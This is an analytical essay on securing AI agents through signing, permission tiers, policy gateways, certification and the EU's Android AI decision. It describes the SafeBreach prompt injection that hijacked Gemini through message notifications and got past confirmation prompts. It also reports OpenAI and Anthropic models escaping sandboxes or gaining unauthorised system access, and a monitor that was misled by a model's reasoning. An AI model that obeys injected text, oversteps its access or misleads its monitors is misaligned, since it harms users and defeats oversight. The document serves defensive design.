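Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX so that it could update the statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

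A signature check would not have helped, because the compiler was the genuine program and Tymshare's own staff had added the code that collected the statistics. Its programmers could not easily have made it refuse such requests either. Hardy points out that users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and that the output code predated the name SYSX. A rule protecting only the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed.

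According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. The output code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

This is a serious problem for permission tiers, because a harmless flaw can become dangerous when an agent is given more access. An AI travel agent that can only search for flights may be harmless even if it treats every web page it reads as reliable. If the platform then moves its developer to a higher tier and the agent gains access to the user's mail, the same flaw becomes dangerous, although neither the code nor the developer has changed.

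Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. But some programs needed more than two, and some kinds of authority didn't involve files. Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable references described earlier. With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no reference to give the compiler for it.

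In a prompt injection attack, the sender of an email is in the same position as Tymshare's user. He has no access to the victim's mailbox, but her agent does, and the agent accepts his text. Separate references are harder to use in an agent than in a compiler. A compiler writes its two files at two known places in the code, so a programmer can attach the right reference to each. An agent has no such fixed places because its model reads the victim's request and the email as one stream of text.

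### A message that could direct Gemini

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, describes such an attack on Google's assistant, Gemini, one of the most trusted agents on any phone. Gemini can read out a user's notifications on Android, and SafeBreach found that it could be made to follow instructions in the text of a WhatsApp, Slack or SMS message. In demonstrations, Gemini opened smart windows, joined a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and read out invented messages in the names of real contacts. It also saved false information to a memory shared with the user's other devices.

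Google already required the user's apparent agreement before Gemini used some of these tools. SafeBreach bypassed this defence by getting the user to say "yes" to what she thought was a harmless question.

SafeBreach reported the flaw on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had stopped the attacks by improving its content classifier, a model that screens text for malicious instructions. Google made the change on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the method against real users (Jungco, 2026, *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*).

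Gemini was the genuine agent, and it had broad access because Google trusted its own assistant. No signer had turned hostile, and nobody had stolen a key. The attacker only needed a way to send the victim a message, not a certificate or a place on any allowlist.

Google's identity helped with the repair because SafeBreach knew whom to contact and Google could protect everyone at once. The repair still took 89 days, and a classifier can miss a new form of attack. SafeBreach began this research to get past the defences Google introduced after an earlier attack through calendar invitations. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that SafeBreach published the details to warn about the continuing risk. SafeBreach sells security testing and gains from such warnings, but Google's response confirms that the flaw was real.

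### Agents that exceeded their scope without an attacker

Two leading developers reported in 2026 that their own models had acted outside their instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was allowed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but got around its sandbox and posted them publicly. OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other failures. Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

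The incidents show that a well-known, well-resourced developer's agent can go beyond its task with no attacker involved. Anthropic adds that its checks before release had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. The incidents can't be used to estimate how often a released agent will overreach, because neither company's incidents involved a signed product on somebody's phone, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

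The remedies had little to do with identity, because both developers already knew whose models these were. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes stronger isolation, explicit statements of what a test may access, and a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run.

The aftermath supports part of the argument for known signers. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter demanding further answers, which it could hardly have done with an anonymous developer. But a signer can answer only for harm that somebody has discovered. In the same letter, the office complained that the earliest incident in Anthropic's account, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later disclosed one from January, which it had found in August.

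### What a signature still justifies

Defenders of signing can reply that critics expect too much of it, since nobody designed code signing to certify each action a program takes. A signature deters hostile authors, lets a platform recall an agent, and identifies someone victims can hold liable. Nothing in the Gemini case counts against Microsoft's rule for Windows agents, which uses signatures to admit and recall agents but not to rank them.

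Liability may reduce accidents as well as deliberate harm. A developer that has to pay when an attacker hijacks its agent through an email has a reason to spend more on preventing such attacks. A known signer may be a rough indication that an agent is better defended, although a direct measurement, such as the certification tests for assistants in the next section, would be more informative. The incentive also weakens if developers can pass the loss on to users. Google's draft warning that users are responsible for what Gemini does on their behalf suggests that developers may be able to do this.

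The reply rescues signing, but it doesn't rescue tiers, because a higher tier also increases what an honest agent can do wrong. The following figures are invented to show how the two effects combine over a year:

| | Unknown signer, narrow access | Known signer, broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is hostile | 2% | 0.01% |
| Chance that it is honest but misled, or overreaches | 1% | 1% |
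| Loss if something goes wrong | $100 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss from hostility | $2.00 | $0.10 |
| Expected loss from being misled or overreaching | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Total expected loss | $3.00 | $10.10 |

If hostile authors were the only danger, the tier would be well worth adopting, because it would give ten times the access with a twentieth of the expected loss. When the other dangers are included, the tier more than triples the expected loss. The total would fall back to $3 only if the known signer's agent were misled or overreached 0.29% of the time, less than a third as often as the unknown signer's.

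Broader access could still be worthwhile. In this example, a user who gains more than $7.10 a year from it should accept the extra risk, and many would gain far more. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues that restricting agents to reading leaves most of their value unused. AWS sells tools for running agents, but its point holds for the travel agent, which is not much use if it can never book anything. The benefits may therefore outweigh the remaining harm for a particular user and a particular permission. A platform has to establish this case by case, and knowing who the signer is provides only part of the evidence.

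A known signer should count for most when an agent reads nothing written by strangers. If an agent tidies a user's spreadsheets on her own machine, the main risks are its developer's intentions and mistakes, so an established signer is a fairly good reason to let it edit more files. For an agent that reads email and web pages, the platform also needs some control over what the agent does after reading them.

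More than 20 security leaders and experts contributed to the rankings in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which placed permission frameworks for agents third for importance. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

### Asking before irreversible actions

A platform can let an agent act freely when the user can undo the result, and ask her first when she can't. Planning a trip might take 200 operations, of which only three are irreversible: paying a non-refundable fare, giving an airline her passport number and emailing the itinerary to a client. She can consider three questions carefully, which she could not do with 200.

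The platform has to know which actions belong on this list. Cancelling a booking can be harmless or expensive, depending on the fare. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list may have treated the removal as just another step towards making a booking. The service that carries out an action is usually best placed to label it irreversible. The agent shouldn't choose the label, because an email that can persuade it to make a payment can probably also persuade it that the payment is refundable.

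The Gemini case shows that a "yes" may not be consent. A confirmation is much stronger evidence of consent if the model can't write the question. The operating system could take the recipient and the amount from the payment request and display them on a screen that the agent can't alter. Android already keeps assistants away from its permission screens for a similar reason. Voice is harder, because people often use it while driving and can't look at the phone. The assistant might have to hold irreversible actions until they have stopped driving.

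Platforms can also make more actions reversible. AWS's design records the state before each action so that an operator can restore it. This would recover an overwritten itinerary, but it could not undo the disclosure of a passport number to a stranger.

### Checking each request against a policy

Users can't approve everything, so some decisions have to come from a written policy. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, separate three facts that a platform might want to establish. Suppose the travel agent asks to pay an airline $400:

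- *Identity binding* ties the evidence to this agent, so that another agent can't use it.
- *Request binding* ties it to this payment, so that the agent can't use it for a different one.
- *Execution binding* would ensure that the payment actually made is the one that somebody checked.

A developer's signature provides none of these for a particular payment. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose that the agent attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. For example, the agent could prove that $400 is within the user's remaining budget without revealing the budget.

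A gateway that checks requests sees a public statement

*x* = (*id*, *h*_q, *h*_c, *pid*, *n*, *t*).

Here *id* identifies the agent, *h*_q is a hash of the request *q*, *h*_c is a hash of the context *c* (such as the current state of the session), *pid* names a version of the policy, *n* is a number for one use only and *t* is a time. The agent keeps its secret key *sk*, a random number *ρ*, the request, the context and its private attributes *a* to itself. It proves that it knows values for which all of these hold:

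- Commit(*sk*, *ρ*) = *id*
- H(*q*) = *h*_q
- H(*c*) = *h*_c
- P(*a*, *q*, *c*) = 1

Commit is a function that fixes a secret value without revealing it, and P is the policy, which returns 1 if it permits the request. Without the condition on *q*, an agent could use a proof for a train ticket to buy a flight. The gateway separately checks that *t* is recent and that nobody has used *n* before, so an old proof can't be used to pay twice.

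The pair built a prototype that covers part of this. It ties a proof to an agent and to a hash of its whole plan, but not to the context or to what the agent finally does. On a desktop computer, preparing, generating and checking a proof took about 0.7 seconds, including program startup. That delay is tolerable before a payment, but proving each request separately would add more than a minute to a task with 100 requests. Using one proof for the whole plan takes less time, but leaves a longer interval in which the agent can depart from the plan. No independent expert has audited the prototype's cryptography.

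A proof generated before an action can't control the action. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest attestation or signed receipts from the software that carries out the request. A gateway can narrow the gap between proof and action by forwarding the approved request itself. AWS places a gateway between the agent and its tools, where it checks every call against rules written in Cedar, a policy language. A single rule that forbids a call overrides all rules that permit it. This simpler arrangement provides most of the protection if the user is willing to let the gateway see the request. The zero-knowledge proof adds privacy and portable evidence but doesn't make the policy stricter.

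The policy matters more than the cryptography. An agent steered to the wrong hotel can still present a valid proof if the price is within the limit, just as it could present a valid delegation token. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández accept that a proof does not establish what the agent intended or whether the policy is the right one. The payment tool suggested earlier, which accepts only a booking the user has selected, would stop this attack regardless of who signed the agent.

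OpenAI found that on long tasks, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. It added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. A monitor can also be misled if it relies on the agent's account of itself. Anthropic tested one set of monitors on its incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems under attack as simulated.

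### Tiers earned by good behaviour

AWS proposes ignoring reputation at the start and giving every new agent the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. The agent then earns a score from 0 to 100 over its latest 50 actions:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | read and list, with two tools |
| Supervised | 41–70 | also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
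| Trusted | 71–90 | execute and modify; the system flags anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | everything, with checks only afterwards |

The score is a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). An agent that scored 60 for safety and 100 for everything else would get 92, enough to remain in the top tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it loses permissions immediately.

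Promotion is deliberately slower. To enter a tier, an agent must score at least five points above the tier's minimum throughout a window of 50 actions, so the top tier requires a score of 96. This stops agents near a boundary from repeatedly moving up and down. If human operators reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70. When one agent delegates to another, the lower of their two tiers applies, so a probationary agent can't gain permissions by delegating to an autonomous one.

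AWS's approach responds to something a signature cannot detect, which is that an honest company's agent may simply be unreliable. It can also catch an agent that gets worse after an update. But 50 actions are not many. If all 50 go well, the formula from the earlier discussion of model replacement gives, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

on similar actions. To show that failures occur no more than once in 10,000 actions, the agent would need a clean run of about 30,000.

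The phrase "similar actions" is a bigger problem, because none of AWS's five measures records how much was at stake. An agent that has correctly listed files 50 times hasn't shown that it would resist a fraudulent invoice, because it had no way to pay one. Each promotion gives the agent tools it has no record of using, and makes it a more attractive target for attackers.

A hostile author can also wait. His agent behaves impeccably on probation, reaches the top tier and copies the mailbox in its next action, before any score can fall. Here the signer's identity is useful after all, because a company with a business to lose is unlikely to try this. A platform could require both conditions and limit the agent to

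T(*s*) ∩ B(*a*),

where B(*a*) is the set of permissions that agent *a* has earned. The signer's tier guards against patient fraudsters, and the earned tier guards against honest developers with poor agents. An agent that meets both conditions may still obey a well-written message.

Tests could supply some of the missing evidence. AWS adds made-up cases, whose correct answers are known, to an agent's ordinary work, and a platform could include a fake payment request for thousands of dollars. The value of such tests depends on the agent treating them as real. When Anthropic recreated its most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using this result to predict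 how they would behave with real systems. It says that building tests that reliably predict behaviour in use is an open research problem.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low".

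Good conduct in low-stakes work is therefore a reason to allow more of the same work, but only a weak reason to allow something new. A platform could have agents earn each permission separately and raise the limits in small steps. The travel agent might have a $50 limit on train tickets for some months before the limit rose to $100, and the increase would give it no further access to the user's mailbox. By contrast, AWS's top tier opens everything at once to an agent with a good average score. A well-behaved agent would then have the kind of unrestricted access that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to grant.

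## Who decides which signers are trusted

Whoever decides which signers belong in a tier also decides which companies can sell a useful agent. On a phone, the platform owner usually decides, and it may sell an agent of its own. Google controls most of the access that an AI assistant needs on Android, and its own assistant, Gemini, already has that access. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open this access to rivals, but allowed the company to require certification for some of the most powerful features.

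### What each decider knows and gains

Suppose a small firm applies for a tier in which its travel agent could operate other apps. At least five parties could decide:

| Decider | What it knows | What it gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | how the system works, and what agents have done on millions of devices | fewer incidents to answer for, and less competition for its own agent |
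| Independent certifier | its test results and whatever the firm discloses | a reputation for strictness |
| Government | the firm's legal identity, owners and court record | fewer scandals, and a way to keep out software it dislikes |
| Employer | its own data, and what its staff need the agent for | less risk of a leak |
| User | the task, and how much a mistake would matter to her | safety from an agent she may not need |

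The platform owner can best judge the technical risk, but it has the clearest conflict of interest. Suppose the travel agent would bring each user $10 of benefit a year and cause $3 of expected harm. A neutral judge would approve the agent, but a platform owner that expected its own assistant to lose $8 of business per user might refuse, and could truthfully cite the $3 of harm to justify the refusal.

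An independent certifier has no rival product, but applicants may look for the most lenient one. If each of *n* certifiers has an independent chance *p* of passing a dangerous agent, and the applicant can try them all, the chance that at least one passes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten certifiers and a 5% error rate, that is about 40%. Certifiers can reduce the risk by sharing their refusals.

Governments already vouch for people's identities. Estonia's identity cards hold keys that people use to make legally binding signatures, and China's rules for a national online identity service took effect in July 2025. Such schemes could establish who is behind a signing key, but checking a person's identity doesn't show whether the agent follows instructions in emails from strangers.

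An employer's decision covers only its own devices and accounts. The user knows best what she wants, but she can't test an agent's defences before she installs it.

### The European Commission's decision on Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law that places special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires Google to give developers free and effective access to hardware and software features that Android controls. The Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what this means for AI services, and adopted its decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features:

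| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | open when the user presses it | no |
| Always-on hotword detection | respond to its own wake word, even with the screen off | no |
| Ambient data | receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | no |
| System-level on-device models | use AI models that come with Android | no |
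| On-device model implementation | install its own models and share them with other apps | no |
| Background execution | keep working while the user does something else | no |
| Centralised access to app data | search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | offer suggestions without being asked | yes |
| Structured on-device integration | call functions in other apps, through AppFunctions | yes |
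| Screen automation | operate other apps' screens, through Computer Control | yes |
| System integration | change settings and control media | yes |

Google must provide all 11 features for free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It can't reserve them for the user's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

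Structured integration covers several of Google's own apps. According to The Hacker News's review of the published measures, a certified assistant will be able to draft Gmail messages, manage calendar events, retrieve documents, read and send text messages, and place phone calls.

Google is not allowed to restrict which apps can ask for access to the six features that don't require certification. Ambient data includes location and screen contents, collected continuously and in the background. Rivals get the same consent prompts as Google's own services, and The Hacker News notes that these are lighter than the ones other developers' apps face today.

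The division makes sense for actions, since an assistant that can operate apps can do more damage than one that only watches. The division protects private data less well. An assistant needs certification to retrieve a user's mail through Google's integration, but an uncertified assistant with the user's consent could read the same mail off the screen while she has it open, and send the text elsewhere. Google can still require process isolation and encryption, and it can ask the Commission to move a feature into the certified group if it gives reasons.

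### What certification may test

Google has to set up a Qualified AI Assistant Programme for the five restricted features. The Hacker News lists four things it may test:

- whether the assistant reconfirms what the user wants before a sensitive or irreversible action;
- whether it minimises accidental disclosure of data;
- whether it meets a basic standard of mobile app security;
- whether its developer has hardened it against attacks that would defeat the user's intentions, such as malicious input or a corrupted supply chain.

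Google must go to the Commission before testing anything beyond the permitted conditions, which also apply to Gemini. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that Google may require an assistant to have advanced reasoning capabilities. Google may also require the developer to keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring the assistant's resilience.

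Most of these conditions concern how well the assistant is built, and the developer's name matters little. This improves on a signature, and reconfirmation also limits an agent that overreaches. But a patient fraudster could submit a well-built assistant and make it malicious after it passes.

Wolters Kluwer objects that the Commission cannot measure conditions such as "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", so people will have to judge each case. The criticism is fair, but the programme's terms could make the wording more precise. A certifier could run a fixed set of prompt injections against every applicant, including Gemini, and publish the share that succeed.

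The terms will also have to cover what happens when a developer replaces the model behind a certified assistant. An assessment may take up to four weeks, so requiring a new one for every model update could delay security fixes by that long. But without any reassessment, an assistant could keep its certificate after the assessed model had been replaced.

### Certifiers, suspension and the user's waiver

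A developer can apply to Google or to an independent Trusted Certification Authority. The Hacker News reports that these authorities certify assistants free of charge, and that Google must accept their certifications without adding conditions. But Google approves the authorities and writes the terms they work under. Those terms must be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and Google has to clear changes to them with the Commission two months in advance.

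The two readings of the measures differ on revocation. Wolters Kluwer says that Google is in charge of revoking "any certification". The Hacker News says that Google can revoke a certifier's status but never a certifier's approval of an assistant. If The Hacker News is right, Google has a narrower emergency power to impose a temporary suspension. To use this power, Google needs a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices can cause severe and immediate harm, and must give that evidence to the Commission and the certifiers. Appeals get an answer within a month.

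Wolters Kluwer complains that the measures don't say how strong the evidence must be, and that Google's tools for remotely disabling apps have a record of false positives. The requirement could also be too strict. If an assistant has a newly discovered flaw but hasn't harmed anyone, and its developer has done nothing wrong, Google might struggle to show harmful "practices" before an attack begins.

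Users can bypass certification altogether. Google must let them waive the requirement for a particular service on a particular device, and it can't hide the option behind Android's developer mode. Let *Q* be the set of certified assistants, *W* the assistants for which the user has waived certification on this phone, and *C* those to which she has given access to a restricted feature. Assistant *a* may use the feature only if

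*a* ∈ (*Q* ∪ *W*) ∩ *C*.

Unlike the earlier intersection rule, the union lets the user grant access that a certifier has refused. This protects her from a platform owner that abuses its position, and it lets an uncertified hobbyist gain access. But a fraudster who would fail certification can also talk a victim through the waiver on the phone.

Apps that an assistant controls have some protection. Screen automation must let an app hide sensitive views from the assistant. Google may also let apps block automation of certain parts, but the decision doesn't require it to.

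### How the April draft became the July decision

The European Commission's *DMA.100220* (2026), the consultation notice for the April draft, promised all apps equal access to the features. The final decision gives Google more control and more time:

| | Draft of 27 April | Decision of 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Features that may require certification | none | five |
| Who may verify assistants | neutral third parties only, for apps on Google Play | Google or a certifier it has approved |
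| Deadline for most features | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027, with Android 18 |
| Deadline for several assistants listening at once | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2028, with Android 19 |
| Progress reports prepared for publication | all | final report on each feature; others if the Commission asks |

Wolters Kluwer counts 13 features in the draft and 12 in the decision, where the Commission counts 11. The difference probably comes from integration with Google's own apps, which the draft listed separately. The Commission no longer lists proactive suggestions as a separate feature.

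Certification is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2025 decision on Apple, which covered connected devices' access to iPhone features. That decision said a gatekeeper may not restrict other companies merely because it doesn't trust them, since trust is a subjective judgement that nobody else can verify. Wolters Kluwer calls the new decision a blatant contradiction. Its likelier explanation is that the Commission now considers agents riskier than connected devices. That would be a reasonable distinction, because agents can read a user's email and act on it, unlike headphones.

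Google must publish draft terms for the programme by 1 February 2027. It must publish the final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May, three months before the features are due.

### Google's and Apple's objections

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the decision "threatens device security by granting external apps sensitive and powerful device permissions". He argues that phone manufacturers vet assistants today and that the decision removes this safeguard. His argument is strongest for screen access and automation, because one bad assistant could expose almost everything a user does on the phone, and users can't assess that risk from a consent prompt.

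The Hacker News supports this by citing an attack that hijacked Gemini through message notifications, which rivals will also be able to access under the decision. If Google's engineers left such a flaw in Gemini, smaller teams will probably leave more. But the attack also shows that an assistant isn't safe just because the platform owner made it.

The certification programme answers much of Walker's objection for the five restricted features, because it lets Google test for this kind of attack. The Commission added the programme after Google complained about the draft. The objection still applies to the other six features and to assistants that users admit through the waiver.

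Apple (2026) responded to the April draft on 13 May, although the decision doesn't bind Apple. It made three arguments that bear on who should decide:

- Only the operating system can enforce safeguards across all apps, and its owner has an incentive to protect users that outside developers don't share.
- The draft relied on consent, but users can't understand how continuous permissions for several assistants interact.
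- Google would have no means of excluding a developer it knew to be misusing its on-device models.

The final decision weakens the argument about consent, since certification adds a check that doesn't depend on the user's understanding, unless the user waives it. The on-device models are among the six features open to everyone, so the complaint about them still largely applies. Apple's claim about incentives is only partly right, because a platform owner that wants to protect users may also want to protect its own assistant from competition.

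Apple proposed that rivals should send their requests to a trusted agent built into the operating system. This seems to be the "Trusted System Agent" that Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) mentions. Apple has published no technical details about it. A travel assistant might request the user's flight number from the system's agent and receive only that, without access to her mailbox. Apple says users would have equivalent ways to summon rivals' assistants, and rivals would compete on the quality of their AI.

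The design resembles the narrow mail tool described earlier. It would keep raw data away from rival assistants, so a hijacked one would have less to leak. But the trusted agent would use AI to interpret requests, so malicious text could mislead it too. The platform owner would decide which requests the agent accepts and could see what users ask competing assistants to do. To treat everyone equally, Apple would have to send its own assistant's requests through the same agent.

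Google may certify rival assistants for five features and suspend them, so Daring Fireball is wrong to claim that the Commission lets Google apply no checks or oversight to them. Its doubts about whether anyone will use the new access are more persuasive. Apple built a way for other companies to run their own browser engines on iPhones in the EU, and none has released one. If the same happens here, Google will have wasted its engineers' time. Google may also delay new AI features in Europe to avoid sharing them.

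### The Commission's case for access

The European Commission argues that rivals can't compete with Gemini on quality if Android withholds what an assistant needs to work. About 60% of European mobile users use Android. Google preinstalls its services on Android devices and reserves functions such as voice activation and acting inside other apps almost exclusively for Gemini. The Commission says in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) that this makes rival assistants less attractive to Android users.

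Home Assistant, an open-source project for controlling smart homes, shows what such a restriction does to a small developer. Nibeaudeau (2026), in *A big win for Android interoperability*, describes its three-year effort to let users summon their own voice assistant with a wake word. Android can listen for "Hey Google" on a low-power chip, in an isolated process that can't use the network, but only Google and the phone's manufacturer have access to that chip. Home Assistant had to listen through the main processor:

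- Battery use rose from roughly 1% to 15%.
- The app needed full access to the microphone, so Android's privacy indicator stayed on.
- Users had to make Home Assistant their default assistant, or it would not survive a restart.

Nibeaudeau took part in the Commission's consultation and wants the access, but the example still counters part of Google's security argument. Google kept rivals out of the isolated process, which pushed them towards a less private method, and the decision gives them access to the safer one. The example doesn't show that opening screen automation is equally safe, since a wake-word detector does much less.

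Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as T-639/26. Google's Oliver Bethell says in Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* that the decisions under appeal would "weaken vital security protections on Android".

According to *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper*, a review by the law firm Macfarlanes dated 2 November 2026, Google also asked for interim relief. Public reports suggest this request covers only a companion decision on sharing search data. An appeal doesn't by itself suspend a Commission decision, so Google must still meet the Android deadlines unless the court rules otherwise.

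### Android developer verification

Google is tightening its control over who can publish Android apps, even as the Commission loosens the company's control over assistants. Nibeaudeau notes that Google's developer verification programme will require every Android developer to pass a central check from 2027. Google announced the programme in August 2025 and scheduled it to begin in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. On phones that ship with Google's services, it covers apps from websites and other stores as well as Google Play.

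Developers must give Google their legal name, address, email and phone number, and may have to upload an identity document. They then register each app's package name and prove that they hold its signing key, which links their legal name to a key that Android could already recognise.

Google's main argument for verification is that fraudsters whose apps it blocks can now return under a new name. Google reported finding over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources than in apps on Google Play. This comparison can't show how much verification would help, because Google Play also reviews the apps themselves. The ClawHub campaign, whose publishers could easily return after a ban, is better evidence.

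F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source apps, said in September 2025 that the programme would end the project in its current form. F-Droid checks an app's published source code, builds the package itself and usually signs it with its own key. It says it can't force volunteer authors to register with Google. Registering their apps in its own name would in effect claim the exclusive right to distribute other people's work.

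Google responded to such criticism by adding a way for experienced users to install unverified apps. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching her, restarts the phone and waits a day. The delay gives the victim of a phone scam time to reconsider. Students and hobbyists can also share apps with a small number of devices without showing an identity document.

Google's rule for unverified apps is stricter than the EU's rule for uncertified assistants. Users must turn on developer mode to begin installing an unverified app, but the Commission forbids Google to require developer mode for waiving an assistant's certification. If both rules apply in Europe, a user who wants an anonymous developer's assistant may have to wait a day to install it, then waive certification to let it control her apps.

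### Developers who can't or won't identify themselves

An identity check takes about as much money, time and privacy from an honest hobbyist as from a fraudster, but the fraudster will go ahead if he expects to gain more than he gives up, as Fox Tempest's customers did. A volunteer who earns nothing from a free app may give up over a small fee and a passport scan, so the check keeps out some useful free software along with some malware.

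Some developers have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone who writes an app for getting around censorship may live under the government that does the censoring, and that government could get her name from Google's records through a court order or a data breach. Developers in countries under US sanctions may be unable to register with an American company.

Certification could exclude small developers even when it is free. Home Assistant's Android team is small, and Nibeaudeau says it relies on community contributions. Such a team may build a safe assistant but lack the written policies and regular security assessments that the EU programme lets Google demand. The Commission's companion decision on search data explicitly excludes some developers. According to The Hacker News, it requires recipients to have an average of 50,000 monthly users in the EU and rejects companies controlled by countries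 that the EU considers a serious cybersecurity risk.

A platform can limit these drawbacks by requiring identification only where it helps. A travel-planning agent from an anonymous author could run in the lowest tier, without network access. Its author would have to identify herself only if the agent needed to read mail or make payments, and even then she could have an organisation such as F-Droid inspect and sign it instead. Google's verification programme requires identification much earlier, before most users can install the app.
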